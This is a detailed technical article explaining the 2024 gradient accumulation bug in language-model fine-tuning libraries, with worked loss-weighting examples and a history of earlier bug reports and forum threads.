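# The 2024 gradient accumulation bug in language-model fine-tuning libraries

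## What a fine-tuning step computes

The 2024 gradient accumulation bug was an error in Hugging Face Transformers, a widely used open-source library of language models, and in many similar training programs. Users could process a batch of training examples at once or split it into parts to save memory. The developers documented the two settings as equivalent, but they produced different models. Daniel and Michael Han showed the discrepancy in *Bugs in LLM Training* (15 October 2024) by dividing batches of 16 examples in different ways, and Hugging Face's *Fixing Gradient Accumulation* (2024) confirmed the error a day later.

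Fine-tuning means continuing to train an existing language model, usually on a much smaller collection of text, so that it performs a particular task or adopts a particular style. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer* describes as the simplest and most common method, the developer trains the model to reproduce example responses. At each step, the program runs some examples through the model and computes the loss, a number that is high when the model predicted the examples badly. It then calculates the gradient, which measures how a small change in each of the model's weights would change the loss. Code called the optimizer then uses the gradient to adjust the weights.

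Fine-tuning typically uses several layers of software. PyTorch, a general-purpose framework, does the arithmetic and calculates gradients. Transformers, maintained by the company Hugging Face, supplies the model code and a ready-made training program, the Trainer class. TRL, from the same company, builds on Transformers with trainers for SFT and other methods of adapting a finished model. Unsloth, the Hans' project, is an open-source framework for fine-tuning on modest hardware. Hugging Face says it is up to twice as fast and uses up to 70% less GPU memory. Many users of these tools train only a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a model whose original weights stay fixed.

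### The loss on one token

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it produces one score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function known as softmax turns the scores into probabilities: it raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. The cross-entropy loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really comes next:

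loss = −log p(correct next token | all earlier tokens)

If a vocabulary has three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The loss is 0.4 if the first token is correct, 1.4 if the second is, and 2.4 if the third is. The loss would be zero if the model gave the correct token a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

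The label, or correct answer, for each position is the next token in the text, so programmers create the labels by shifting the sequence one place. Hugging Face's *Gradient accumulation* points out that this leaves the first token of every sequence out of the loss, because the model has no earlier token to predict it from. A sequence of 100 tokens therefore gives 99 predictions.

### Padding, masking and the two reductions

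A GPU handles a batch as a rectangular table with one example in each row, so all the rows must be the same length. Real examples vary in length, so the program usually pads the shorter rows by adding copies of a dummy token until they match the longest row in the batch.

The code that prepares the data replaces the label at each padded position with −100 so that the model does not learn to predict padding. Real tokens are numbered from zero upwards, so −100 cannot be mistaken for one. Most of these programs call PyTorch's *CrossEntropyLoss* function, which has a setting named `ignore_index` that defaults to −100, so a position with that label adds nothing to the loss or the gradient.

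The same number also marks prompt tokens to be left out of the loss. A developer who fine-tunes a model on questions and answers generally wants it to learn to write only the answers. When a dataset stores prompts and completions separately, TRL's SFT trainer by default computes the loss only on the completions. The model still reads the prompt as context.

The positions left after both kinds of masking are the target tokens, which the model trains to predict. Their number can vary widely between examples. A long document followed by a yes-or-no question may have two target tokens, while a one-line request for an essay may have a thousand.

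PyTorch combines the separate token losses into one number, using a "reduction", so that it can calculate a gradient. The "sum" reduction adds the losses up. The "mean" reduction, which is the default, divides that sum by the number of targets that do not carry the ignored label. Suppose a row has four positions, with losses of 0.4, 1.4 and 2.4 on the first three and the ignored label, −100, on the last. The sum is 4.2, and the mean is 1.4 because PyTorch divides by three, leaving out the padded position.

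Before the October 2024 fix, the default language-model loss in Transformers called this function without specifying a reduction, so it returned the mean over the target tokens in that call. Trainer and many other trainers used this built-in loss for convenience.

Some training runs avoid most padding by packing several texts into rows of one fixed length. Hugging Face's *Reducing Memory Usage* describes several ways to do this. The simplest joins the whole dataset into one long stream and cuts it into equal blocks, which may split an example. A more careful method looks for the combination of whole examples that best fills each row. Packed batches all hold about the same number of tokens. According to Hugging Face's documentation of the time, an older version of TRL had a tool that restricted the loss to completions, but it worked only with packing switched off. Users of that tool therefore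 trained on separate examples with uneven numbers of targets.

### Why large batches run out of memory

Developers rarely update the weights after a single example, because the gradient from one example is a noisy estimate of the gradient over the whole dataset. Averaging over many examples reduces the noise, but how much fine-tuning needs large batches is disputed. *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, whose subtitle calls gradient accumulation wasteful, reports that in its experiments, training with batches as small as one example was stable and did at least as well as training with larger batches for the same amount of computation. Still, the common view has been that small batches make training unstable, and published recipes often specify batches larger than one GPU can hold.

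The obstacle is the memory needed for intermediate results. Hugging Face's *Visualize and understand GPU memory in PyTorch* (2024) describes a training step on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with about 1.5 billion weights. At 32-bit precision, the weights occupy 6 GB. AdamW, a standard optimizer, uses another 12 GB to keep two running statistics for every weight. Neither amount depends on the batch size.

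In the forward pass, the model turns input tokens into predictions, and PyTorch stores each layer's outputs, called activations, because it needs them to calculate the gradients. Activations accumulate in memory layer by layer until the program computes the loss. During the backward pass, PyTorch works back through the layers, calculating gradients and discarding activations as it goes. Activation memory is proportional to the number of rows times their length. With 16 rows of 256 tokens, memory use peaked in the forward pass. With 2 rows, it peaked during the optimizer's update because the activations were much smaller.

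Padding increases activation memory further, since it extends every row to the length of the batch's longest example. LoRA reduces the memory needed for gradients and optimizer statistics because it trains few weights, but the full model's activations still take more memory as the batch grows.

### Gradient accumulation, step by step

Gradient accumulation gets around the memory limit by spreading one update over several smaller passes. This works because the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients. A program can therefore process a batch in parts, adding each part's gradients to a running total and discarding its activations before starting the next.

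Suppose a developer wants 32 examples per update and has a GPU with room for 8. Each group of 8 is a micro-batch, the set of examples that goes through one forward and backward pass on one device. The 32 examples that contribute to the update are the effective batch. The loop then runs as follows:

1. **Forward.** The model processes the first micro-batch of 8, and the program computes its loss. In the conventional version of the loop, the program divides this loss by 4, the number of micro-batches.
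2. **Backward.** PyTorch calculates the gradient of that loss and frees the activations.
3. **Add.** PyTorch adds the new gradient to the total already stored for each weight. The program repeats these three operations for the second, third and fourth micro-batches.
4. **Update.** The optimizer changes the weights once, using the accumulated total.
5. **Reset.** The program sets the stored gradients to zero, ready for the next 32 examples.

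The third operation takes no extra code because PyTorch's *torch.autograd.backward* adds to the stored gradient by default. A programmer who does not want accumulation has to clear the old values before each new pass. The division by 4 turns the sum of four mean losses into their average, so that the update does not become four times too large.

*Performance and Scalability*, an older Hugging Face guide, reports a test in which gradient accumulation cut memory use from 14,949 MB to 8,681 MB. The test used the language model BERT-large, rows of 512 tokens and a GPU with 16 GB of memory. The first run processed four examples at once, and the second processed them one at a time with four accumulation steps. The second run took 66 seconds instead of 58 because a GPU works more efficiently on several examples in parallel. The guide therefore recommends fitting as many examples on the GPU as possible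 and accumulating only to make up the difference. For a batch of 64 on this machine, that means 16 micro-batches of 4 rather than 64 micro-batches of 1. The guide describes the two arrangements as having the same effective batch size and recommends the first only because it uses the GPU better.

### The same operation on several devices

A developer with several GPUs can process the parts of a batch in parallel. In data-parallel training, each GPU holds a copy of the model and runs a forward and a backward pass on its own share of the batch. The GPUs then exchange and average their gradients so that every copy makes the same update. Hugging Face's older guide describes this as nearly the same idea as accumulation, except that the passes run in parallel on several machines instead of one after another on a single machine.

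A training run can combine the two techniques. Four GPUs that each process micro-batches of 12 examples, with three accumulation steps, have an effective batch of 4 × 12 × 3 = 144 examples. Any assumption about how to average the parts of a batch therefore applies to large multi-GPU runs as well as to a hobbyist's single GPU.

According to PyTorch's documentation, users can in most cases treat a model trained with DistributedDataParallel (DDP) as the same as an ordinary model on a single GPU. A reply in the PyTorch forum thread *How can I keep the batch_size per gpu in DDP?* says the two are mathematically equivalent only if each device processes an equal share of the examples and the loss on two examples together equals the average of their separate losses. The reply adds that in practice applications usually do not have to meet these conditions.

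### The promise of equivalence

Users of gradient accumulation were assured that splitting a batch would not change the result. Hugging Face's current documentation still describes the single update after four micro-batches as the "same update as if batch_size × 4". A member of the Transformers team wrote in *PyTorch, Gradient Accumulation, and the dreaded lack of reproducability* (2024) that a batch size of 8 with 4 accumulation steps should be "exactly equivalent" to a batch size of 32 with none. The only differences to expect were tiny ones from rounding in computer arithmetic.

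Much ordinary practice depended on this assurance. If it holds, people can choose the micro-batch size to suit their hardware without affecting what the model learns. A published fine-tuning recipe need only state the effective batch size. Someone with a smaller GPU can halve the micro-batch, double the number of accumulation steps, and expect essentially the same model.

*Performing gradient accumulation with 🤗 Accelerate*, a tutorial for Hugging Face's library for running training loops on different hardware, also includes a demonstration that users can run. The demonstration trains two copies of a one-weight model to double a number, using the numbers 1 to 8 and their doubles as data and mean squared error as the loss. Both weights start at zero. One copy processes all eight numbers at once, and the other accumulates gradients over four micro-batches of two. After one update, both weights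 print as 2.04000. Every micro-batch in the demonstration contains exactly two values to predict, but micro-batches of text seldom contain equal numbers of target tokens.

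## Why an average of averages gives the wrong loss

The Accelerate demonstration works only because its micro-batches are equal in size. If one micro-batch contains 10 target tokens and another contains 100, averaging their mean losses gives the 10 tokens as much total weight as the 100.

### The two formulas

Suppose a program splits an effective batch into K micro-batches. Let nₖ be the number of target tokens in micro-batch k, and let Sₖ be the sum of their losses. Full-batch training uses the per-token mean, which is the total loss divided by the total number of targets:

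correct loss = ΣSₖ / Σnₖ

Hugging Face gave the same definition when it announced its fix. The faulty trainers instead took the mean loss of each micro-batch, Sₖ/nₖ, and averaged those K numbers:

faulty loss = (1/K) × Σ(Sₖ / nₖ)

This mean of means comes from combining two reasonable defaults, PyTorch's mean reduction and the accumulation loop's division by K. When the loop averages the losses, it has no record of how many tokens each one covers.

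Atry's 2023 bug report, *Sum loss instead of mean loss should be used if gradient accumulation*, uses texts of 11 and 101 tokens. They have 10 and 100 targets, since the model does not predict a text's first token. Suppose each text forms its own micro-batch, and the mean loss is 3.0 on the short text and 2.0 on the long one. The summed losses are then 30 and 200. The correct loss is the total divided by the number of targets, 230/110, or 2.09. The faulty loss is the average of the two means, (3.0 + 2.0)/2, or 2.50, which is about a fifth too high.

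### How much each token counts

The loss affects the model only through its gradient, and each token's gradient is multiplied by the same weight as its loss. The correct formula gives every token a weight of 1/Σnₖ, while the faulty formula uses 1/(K × nₖ), which depends on the token's micro-batch.

| | Short text | Long text |
|---|---|---|
| Target tokens | 10 | 100 |
| Mean loss | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Correct weight of each token | 1/110 = 0.0091 | 1/110 = 0.0091 |
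| Faulty weight of each token | 1/20 = 0.05 | 1/200 = 0.005 |
| Correct share of the total weight | 9% | 91% |
| Faulty share of the total weight | 50% | 50% |

Each token of the short text therefore counts ten times as much as a token of the long one. In general, a token's faulty weight is its correct weight multiplied by (average n)/nₖ, where average n is the average number of targets per micro-batch and nₖ is the number in the token's own micro-batch. Here the average is 55, so the short text's tokens have 5.5 times their correct weight and the long text's tokens have 0.55 times theirs.

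The mean of means is a coherent loss function, and *Generative Representational Instruction Tuning* (Muennighoff, Su and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a deliberate option. A developer can weight every token in a batch equally, weight every example equally regardless of length, or compromise by averaging over tokens within subsets of the batch and then weighting the subsets equally. The faulty trainers made this compromise by accident, with the micro-batches as the subsets. They weighted all examples equally when each micro-batch held one text, and all tokens equally when the whole batch ran in a single pass. Whichever weighting a developer prefers, it should not change with the number of texts that fit in GPU memory.

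### When the faulty loss is too high and when it is too low

In the example the faulty loss is higher than the correct one, but this is not always the case. Let mₖ = Sₖ/nₖ be the loss per token in micro-batch k. The faulty loss is the average of m over the K micro-batches. Since Sₖ = nₖ × mₖ, the correct loss is average(n × m)/average(n).

The covariance of n and m is average(n × m) − average(n) × average(m). It is positive if micro-batches with more targets tend to have a higher loss per token, and negative if they tend to have a lower one. Substituting it into the correct loss gives:

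correct loss = average(m) + Cov(n, m)/average(n)

faulty loss − correct loss = −Cov(n, m)/average(n)

In the example, average(n × m) is 115 and average(n) × average(m) is 55 × 2.5 = 137.5, so the covariance is −22.5. Dividing the covariance by −55 gives 0.41, the gap between 2.50 and 2.09.

The faulty loss is thus too high only when micro-batches with fewer targets have a higher loss per token. Swapping the two mean losses, so that the short text has 2.0 and the long one 3.0, raises the correct loss to 320/110, or 2.91. The faulty loss stays at 2.50, which is now too low by the same 0.41.

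If both texts have a mean loss of 2.5, the two formulas give exactly the same loss. The gradient will usually still be wrong, because the tokens have the wrong weights. The identity also holds for the gradient with respect to any single model parameter, with mₖ as the micro-batch's mean gradient instead of its mean loss. Two runs can therefore print the same loss but update the model differently.

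Whether short texts have a higher loss per token depends on the data. One reason to expect it is that early tokens have less context to predict them from, and short texts contain only early tokens. But a one-word answer to an easy question may be highly predictable.

In the PyTorch forum thread *Gradient accumulation gives different results compared to full batch*, a user training an image captioner split the same 64 examples in two ways, with dropout and shuffling switched off. At the first step, the loss was 4.0953 with four micro-batches of 16 and 4.0978 with sixteen micro-batches of 4. The model had not yet changed, so differences in training cannot explain the gap. The user found that more accumulation steps generally meant a higher initial loss, which suggests a negative covariance between a micro-batch's token count and its mean loss, although the losses in these two runs differ by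 only 0.06%.

Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) got a different result in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, when they fine-tuned a model on about 46,000 mathematics problems with worked solutions. Correcting the mean of means in the training framework OpenRLHF made the loss fluctuate less from step to step but did not change its average. The covariance in their data must therefore have been close to zero on average.

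The extra fluctuation is to be expected, because the faulty formula gives a mean over 10 tokens the same weight as a less noisy mean over 100. If token losses were independent and had equal variance, the variance of the faulty loss in the 10-and-100 example would be (1/4) × (1/10 + 1/100) = 0.0275 times that of a single token's loss. The variance of the correct loss would be 1/110, or about 0.0091, times that of a single token's loss, which is about a third as much. Losses within a text are not independent, so the factor of three is only illustrative.

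### Unsloth's proof that the loss is always higher

Daniel and Michael Han reported that the loss in their tests was always higher with more accumulation steps. They first wrote only that the loss would be "different (higher or lower)", but then offered a proof that, for two micro-batches of two texts each, ordinary accumulation "will always have a higher loss than a full batch".

The proof replaces the summed loss of each text with the average summed loss, L. If the two micro-batches have *a* and *b* targets, the faulty loss becomes L/a + L/b and the correct loss becomes 4L/(a + b). Dividing one by the other gives:

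faulty loss / correct loss = (a + b)² / (4ab)

This ratio is never below 1, because (a + b)² − 4ab equals (a − b)², which cannot be negative. The Hans first check four texts of equal length, which give a ratio of exactly 1. They then change the length of one text by a small amount ε and find that the numerator exceeds the denominator by ε².

The algebra is right, but substituting the same L for every text assumes the conclusion. L is a summed loss, so a text with a tenth of the tokens would have ten times the loss per token, and the covariance between target count and loss per token must be negative whenever the counts differ. In the 10-and-100 example, this assumption splits the total loss of 230 into 115 for each text, or 11.5 per token for the short one and 1.15 for the long one. The faulty loss would then be 6.33, three times the correct 2.09. With the example's actual losses, it is only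 a fifth too high.

Exchanging the two mean losses gives a counterexample to the claim that the faulty loss is always too high. The same happens in the Hans' case of two texts per micro-batch. If one micro-batch has two 10-token texts with a mean loss of 2.0 and the other has two 100-token texts with a mean loss of 3.0, the faulty loss is again too low. The Hans add after their proof that they still have to show the inequality in the other direction. Their training curves are good evidence that the loss was too high on the data they used, but they don't establish a rule for other datasets.

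### When the error vanishes and how fast it shrinks

If every micro-batch has the same number of targets, K × nₖ equals Σnₖ, so the weights are correct for any data. The post *PyTorch, Gradient Accumulation, and the dreaded lack of reproducability* identifies equal counts as the hidden assumption behind the mean reduction.

For many kinds of model, it is harmless to assume that micro-batches are equal in size. *Micro Batch Streaming* (Piao, Synn and colleagues, 2021) proves that dividing each micro-batch's loss by the number of micro-batches restores the full-batch gradient. The paper works with images and defines the batch as a number of equal-sized micro-batches, so the proof holds for that case. The error returns when the images don't divide evenly. The paper's algorithm rounds the number of micro-batches up, so with a limit of 4 images per micro-batch, it would split 10 images into groups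 of 4, 4 and 2. Each image in the last group would then have a weight of 1/6, and each of the others 1/12, when all should have 1/10.

Packing gives language models nearly the same protection. Limozin and colleagues trace the error to code written for pretraining, the initial training of a model on large amounts of text, where packing gives every device the same number of active tokens. Developers reused the code for SFT, where that number varies at almost every step. On GitHub, the developers of torchtune, PyTorch's fine-tuning library, described a similar oversight. Their test that accumulation matched full-batch training used samples of equal length. Before their fix, it would have failed on samples of different lengths.

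Packing equalizes the number of tokens, however, and the formulas depend on the number of *targets*. If the program masks the prompts, a packed row of 2,048 tokens may contain 1,800 targets when it holds essays, but only 60 when it holds long documents with brief answers. Together AI's *Gradient Accumulation & Token Normalization*, which documents the company's xorl training framework, states that packed micro-batches can contain different numbers of valid tokens. Packing reliably removes the error only if nearly every token is a target.

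With unpacked text, the size of the error also depends on which texts share a micro-batch. Suppose two texts have 10 targets each, two have 100 each, and each micro-batch holds two texts. Pairing short with short and long with long gives micro-batches of 20 and 200 targets, and the short texts' tokens again count ten times as much as the long texts' tokens. Pairing each short text with a long one gives 110 targets in both micro-batches, and the error disappears. With random shuffling, the same text can have a different weight in each epoch.

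Larger micro-batches make extreme differences in target counts less likely. Suppose the number of targets per text has a standard deviation of *c* times its mean. If the program puts *b* randomly chosen texts in each micro-batch, the mean number of targets per micro-batch grows in proportion to *b*, but the standard deviation grows only with √*b*. The standard deviation is therefore about *c*/√*b* times the mean. If *c* is 1, this is 100% of the mean for one text, 50% for four and 25% for sixteen. This calculation does not apply if the program groups texts of similar length, as some do to reduce padding, because long texts then do not offset short ones within a micro-batch.

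As the number of texts per pass, b, grows, the expected gap in the loss shrinks faster than the variation in the weights. By the covariance identity, the gap depends on how much the target counts vary, how much the loss per token varies, and how closely the two are correlated. Both kinds of variation shrink roughly as 1/√b, so the gap shrinks roughly as 1/b. For a fixed effective batch of N texts, the gap is approximately proportional to 1/b − 1/N, which is zero when the whole batch fits in one pass. Splitting 16 texts into single examples should therefore produce about fifteen times the average gap of splitting them into two groups of eight, although the approximation is crude for such small groups.

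Adding accumulation steps without enlarging the micro-batches does not remove the error, because short micro-batches still get as much weight as long ones. The larger effective batch averages out some of the random fluctuation, but if short texts differ systematically from long ones, the bias remains however many micro-batches the program adds.

### Devices as further micro-batches

Data-parallel training produces the same error even without gradient accumulation, because each device computes a gradient from its own mean loss and the devices then average these gradients. With D devices and K micro-batches on each, a token in a micro-batch of n targets has a weight of 1/(D × K × n). A token therefore gets the same weight whether four GPUs process one text each or one GPU processes all four texts in turn.

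Together AI uses the example of two devices with 900 and 100 valid tokens. Averaging their gradients gives each device half of the total weight, so a token on the second device counts nine times as much as one on the first. To fix this, xorl counts the valid tokens across all devices and micro-batches before the first forward pass, for a total of 1,000 in this example. It then multiplies each micro-batch's mean loss by that micro-batch's share of the total. Finally, it sums the gradients across devices instead of averaging them, because the scaling has already divided the loss by the total token count.

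*PG-SFT* (2026), which introduces a method for fine-tuning AI agents, likewise uses a single divisor for all the devices and micro-batches in an update. If each device instead divided by the total number of targets across its own micro-batches, tokens on the same device would have equal weights, but a device with few targets would still have as much influence as a device with many.

### Errors of weighting and errors of scale

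Mistakes in dividing the loss can cause a scale error or a weighting error. A scale error multiplies every token's weight by the same number, so the gradient has the wrong length but the right direction. A weighting error changes the tokens' weights relative to one another, which can change the gradient's direction.

With equal micro-batches, forgetting to divide by K causes only a scale error, which is the error Piao and colleagues set out to correct. The mean of means has only a weighting error, since the faulty weights in the table sum to 10 × 0.05 + 100 × 0.005 = 1, just as the correct ones do. The two errors are easy to confuse. The user who worked out the cause in the PyTorch forum thread compared (loss A + loss B)/17, for texts of 7 and 10 tokens, with loss A/7 + loss B/10. The second expression has the wrong relative weights and is also about twice too large because it leaves out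 the division by 2.

Common optimizers are largely insensitive to the scale of the gradient. Adam, on which AdamW is based, keeps a running average of each model weight's gradient and another of the squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second to determine the step. *Adam: A Method for Stochastic Optimization* (Kingma and Ba, 2014) points out that multiplying every gradient by a factor c multiplies the first average by c and the second by c², so the factors cancel after the square root is taken. With plain gradient descent, however, a gradient four times too large has the same effect as a learning rate four times too high.

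Adam cannot undo a weighting error. Suppose that for one model parameter, the mean gradient is +3 on the short text and −1 on the long text. The correct gradient is (10 × 3 − 100 × 1)/110, or −0.64. The faulty gradient is (3 − 1)/2, or +1. On the first update, Adam moves each parameter by almost exactly the learning rate, in the direction opposite to its gradient, so the faulty gradient lowers this parameter by about the amount Adam should have raised it.

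*CreditFilter* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) shows that Adam cancels a scale error exactly only if the same factor applies to the entire history of gradients. If the factor changes partway through a run, Adam needs time to adjust. In the paper's calculation, which uses Adam's usual settings, a constant gradient becomes four times larger after 100 updates. Ten updates after the change, the step is 1.89 times its former size, and 300 updates after the change it is still 1.12 times that size.

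A trainer that sums the token losses without dividing them has this problem continually, because its scale factor is the number of targets, which changes with every batch. Adam adapts to the typical gradient size but not to each change, so updates with many targets have more influence than updates with few.

Adam's formula includes a small constant, ε, usually 10⁻⁸, to prevent division by zero. *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* (2024) notes that if gradients become smaller than ε, the constant dominates the denominator and the gradients' scale no longer cancels. A scale error that makes gradients much too small can therefore still change Adam's updates.

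Many trainers also use gradient clipping, which *Adafactor* (2018) describes as scaling down the whole gradient whenever its norm, or overall length, exceeds a fixed threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1 and the correct gradient has a norm of 0.5, so no clipping should occur. If the program doesn't divide by K = 8, the norm becomes 4 and the program clips it to 1, leaving the gradient twice as large as it should be, rather than eight times. If the correct norm were already above 1, clipping would remove the scale error completely. Clipping can thus make an error that would affect every update equally have its full effect on some updates and none on others, so a program must divide by the target count before it clips, as xorl does.

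*Harnessing large-language models to generate private synthetic text* (2023) compares losses with and without normalization by token count in differentially private training, which limits what a model can reveal about any single training example and requires gradient clipping. On a dataset of Yelp reviews, the unnormalized loss needed a clipping threshold of about 2,000 and gave an accuracy of about 0.29, while the normalized loss gave 0.43 with a threshold of 1. The advantage became small when the researchers searched thoroughly for the best threshold and learning rate, so tuning can compensate for much of the effect of a wrongly scaled loss.

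Changing the clipping threshold or learning rate cannot correct wrong relative weights, because clipping multiplies the whole gradient by a single number and does not change its direction. The gradient's norm is not a reliable way to detect the problem either. When Limozin and colleagues corrected the mean of means in OpenRLHF, the gradient norms they recorded did not noticeably change.

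## Reports of the error before October 2024 and why it persisted

For years before the October 2024 fix, users asked in forums why gradient accumulation changed their results. Most got a wrong explanation or no answer. At least two users worked out that the mean of means was the cause, and one of them, Atry, told the Transformers developers in July 2023, fifteen months before the fix.

### Forum threads from 2018 onwards

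Kerem Turgutlu came close to identifying the problem while writing an accumulation feature for fastai, another deep-learning library. In the forum thread *Accumulating Gradients*, about the fastai version released in October 2018, he reported that accumulated gradients matched the full-batch gradient only if the loss function used the sum reduction. He proposed summing the losses, counting the examples in all the micro-batches, and dividing the gradients by that count before the update. On text, this method would have given every token the same weight, but the gradients would have had the wrong scale because it counts examples, not target tokens.

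Turgutlu was testing on images with one label each, so he had no reason to think about tokens. The mismatch he reported was probably a scale error too, since he described it as the difference between an average and a *sum* of averages. He said he did not know whether correcting it would improve performance in practice.

Another fastai user then compared a batch of 32 pet photographs with four micro-batches of 8. The error rate differed by about 25% between the two settings but barely changed between repeated runs of the same setting. The participants first suspected the learning-rate schedule and the optimizer, then batch normalization, a type of layer common in image models. This layer rescales its inputs using the mean and variance of the examples in the current pass, so four passes over 8 images give different outputs from one pass over 32, regardless of the loss formula. A participant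 in *Accumulating Gradients* noted that most articles about accumulation did not mention this, and guessed that their writers had never checked whether the accuracy matched.

In threads about language models, people also usually suspected batch normalization, although most of these models use layer normalization instead. Layer normalization rescales the values at each token separately, so how a program splits the batch does not affect it. In *Question about Gradient Accumulation step in Trainer*, a user who knew this asked whether 16 examples per GPU would give the same performance as four micro-batches of 4. Someone replied that it would be "the exact same thing". That is right for tasks with one label per example, but not for text with varying numbers of target tokens.

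The user who started *Gradient accumulation averages over gradient* asked why Hugging Face's code averaged the gradients of the micro-batches when "accumulation" suggested adding them up, and why multi-GPU training averaged them as well. The reply explained that the cross-entropy loss is usually already an average over the batch, and that averaging over the accumulation steps is its "natural extension". This explains why the code divided by the number of micro-batches, but the reply did not address micro-batches of different sizes. The user, who was already getting different results from the two settings, then asked whether batch normalization and dropout were responsible.

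The mistake was easy to miss because averaging the means of equal-sized groups gives the correct overall mean. In *Compute the whole gradient of a mini-batch using the accumulated gradient*, someone suggested summing the losses and dividing by the total batch size. The user who had asked for help replied that this should make no difference, and gave the numbers 4, 7, 12 and 15 as an example. Their mean is 9.5, and averaging the mean of the first two (5.5) with the mean of the last two (13.5) also gives 9.5. But if the first group contains only the 4 and the second contains the other three, the group means are 4 and 11.33, which average 7.67.

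### Differences that had other causes

Some of these users were seeing real differences that had another cause. In *Performance gap between `batch_size==32` and `batch_size==8, gradient_accumulation==4`*, a user who got significantly poorer results with accumulation traced the gap to dropout, a technique that randomly switches off part of the network during training. Two such runs differ even with the same random seed, because a program that processes 8 examples at a time draws its random numbers in a different arrangement from one that processes 32. However, dropout alone does not explain why the accumulated run was worse. The user's code also added the four losses without dividing by four, which would have made the gradient four times too large if each loss was a mean.

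The most careful early test appears in the PyTorch forum thread *Does number of gradient accumulation steps affect model's performance?*. The first user had accepted batch normalization as the likely reason for varying results with RoBERTa, a language model. A later user pointed out that RoBERTa uses layer normalization and compared a batch of 16 with two micro-batches of 8. They fixed the random seeds, put the model in evaluation mode (which switches off dropout), froze the weights of the normalization layers and disabled gradient clipping. The two runs still diverged significantly after a few steps.

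The mean of means probably did not cause this divergence, because both micro-batches had eight targets, one for each multiple-choice question. The user suspected rounding, which is plausible. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same gradients in a different order can give slightly different totals. The size of Adam's first step hardly depends on the size of the gradient, so a tiny rounding difference can reverse a full-sized step for a weight whose gradient is close to zero. This explanation assumes the test used Adam, but the user did not name the optimizer, and nobody in the thread established the cause. The test used Transformers 4.3.2, so it took place no earlier than February 2021.

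Daniel and Michael Han credit Zhaofeng Wu with discovering the bug in 2021. They write that Wu, like Benjamin Marie in 2024, showed that gradient accumulation gave a higher loss than full-batch training. Daniel Han said on Reddit (danielhanchen, 2024) that the problem had been unsolved for "like 4-5 years", which would put its discovery in 2019 or 2020.

Two relevant posts on the Hugging Face forum in 2023 received no replies. The first, "Using gradient_accumulation_steps does not give the same results", dates from 18 February and is listed among the related topics under logvinata's *Questions about steps with gradient accumulation* (2023). The second, *Any incompatibility of gradient_accumulation with the streaming data?*, dates from 10 July. Its writer was training a LoRA adapter for the language model LLaMA on eight GPUs and found that more accumulation steps made both training and evaluation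 loss much worse after the same number of updates. The writer suspected the way the program streamed data from disk.

The weighting error was present in that run if the texts varied in length, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation. With eight GPUs, the program already averaged eight separate means without gradient accumulation. By the approximation 1/b − 1/N, going from one accumulation step to eight would increase the expected gap in the loss by only about an eighth. Anyone trying to identify the bug from forum complaints would therefore have had to distinguish it from several unrelated problems with the same symptom.

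### Issue #24725

Atry opened issue #24725 on the Transformers GitHub page in July 2023 and called the problem "a design issue, not a runtime error". Atry used two texts of 11 and 101 tokens to show that splitting a batch changed the gradient.

The first person to reply agreed that this description was correct and explained that each model class calculated its own loss, with access only to the batch in the current forward pass. They said the easiest fix was to change the Trainer so that it multiplied each mean loss by its number of meaningful tokens to recover the sum, then accumulated gradients from the sums. Atry answered that this kind of conversion could reduce numerical precision.

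The discussion then turned to the proposal in the issue's title, that Transformers should use a summed loss. A maintainer, ydshieh, rejected this as "a big breaking change". The objection was reasonable because many people called the models from their own training loops, and a summed loss would have made their gradients hundreds or thousands of times larger. The maintainers also doubted that summing would make a big difference if the program still took some kind of mean at the end, such as dividing by the number of non-padding tokens in all the micro-batches. But dividing by that total is the correct method, and the Trainer did not do it.

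Atry also argued that a mean loss changes the effective learning rate per token whenever the batch size changes. This is a separate issue that arises even without accumulation. Raising it in the same thread may have made the accumulation bug look like part of a general disagreement about how to define a loss.

Another reply repeated that the developers could not make a breaking change across all models, and added that users who disliked the built-in loss could calculate their own outside the model. When Atry asked about the Trainer, the reply was that it already divided the loss by the number of accumulation steps. Automated tests, according to the reply, ensured that a batch of X examples gave the same result as *g* micro-batches of X/*g*, but in Atry's example the results differed.

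Atry responded with a fuller calculation for the two texts, and the conversation moved on to whether the models' loss functions ignored padding. A maintainer asked to hear about any model whose loss function did not. Atry admitted misreading that part of the code and corrected the earlier comments. The mistake did not affect the original report, because two texts in separate micro-batches need no padding.

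Some time later, another user wrote that accumulation had given much worse results than a large batch on each device. This user suspected that the Trainer was averaging the average losses of groups (macro-averaging) when it should have averaged the losses over all the individual tokens (micro-averaging). The user called the problem "so critical" for language models that results must be suboptimal without a fix, but gave no measurements. No maintainer responded, and a bot then marked the issue as stale because it had no recent comments.

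### The image captioner

The user training an image captioner independently made the same diagnosis in the PyTorch thread *Gradient accumulation gives different results compared to full batch*. The captioner combined GPT-2 with an image encoder released in spring 2023, so the thread cannot be older than that.

This user succeeded where the RoBERTa tester had not, partly because they compared the losses at the first step, before the optimizer, the learning-rate schedule or rounding errors from many updates could affect them. The user also calculated the total loss in two ways, first by adding the micro-batch losses and dividing by the number of steps, then by dividing each loss before adding. The totals were identical, so rounding in that sum was not the cause either.

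The user also wrote a simpler test using MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and found only very slight differences. Every MNIST image has one label, so the mean of means is correct there, and one would expect only a small difference from rounding. After working out the cause, the user asked whether it would make sense to sum the losses and divide by the number of tokens in the effective batch. Nobody in the thread confirmed this formula, which Hugging Face later adopted. The next reply suggested two PyTorch settings to make GPU calculations more repeatable, which could not have corrected the loss.

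### The loss calculation inside each model

The best-documented reason the bug persisted is the design that the maintainers described to Atry. The model code had the individual token losses, but only for one micro-batch at a time, while the Trainer handled all the micro-batches but used only the mean loss that the model returned for each. Hugging Face gave a similar account in October 2024. The developers had never meant the built-in loss to be customizable and expected users with different needs to calculate their own, yet the Trainer relied on the built-in loss.

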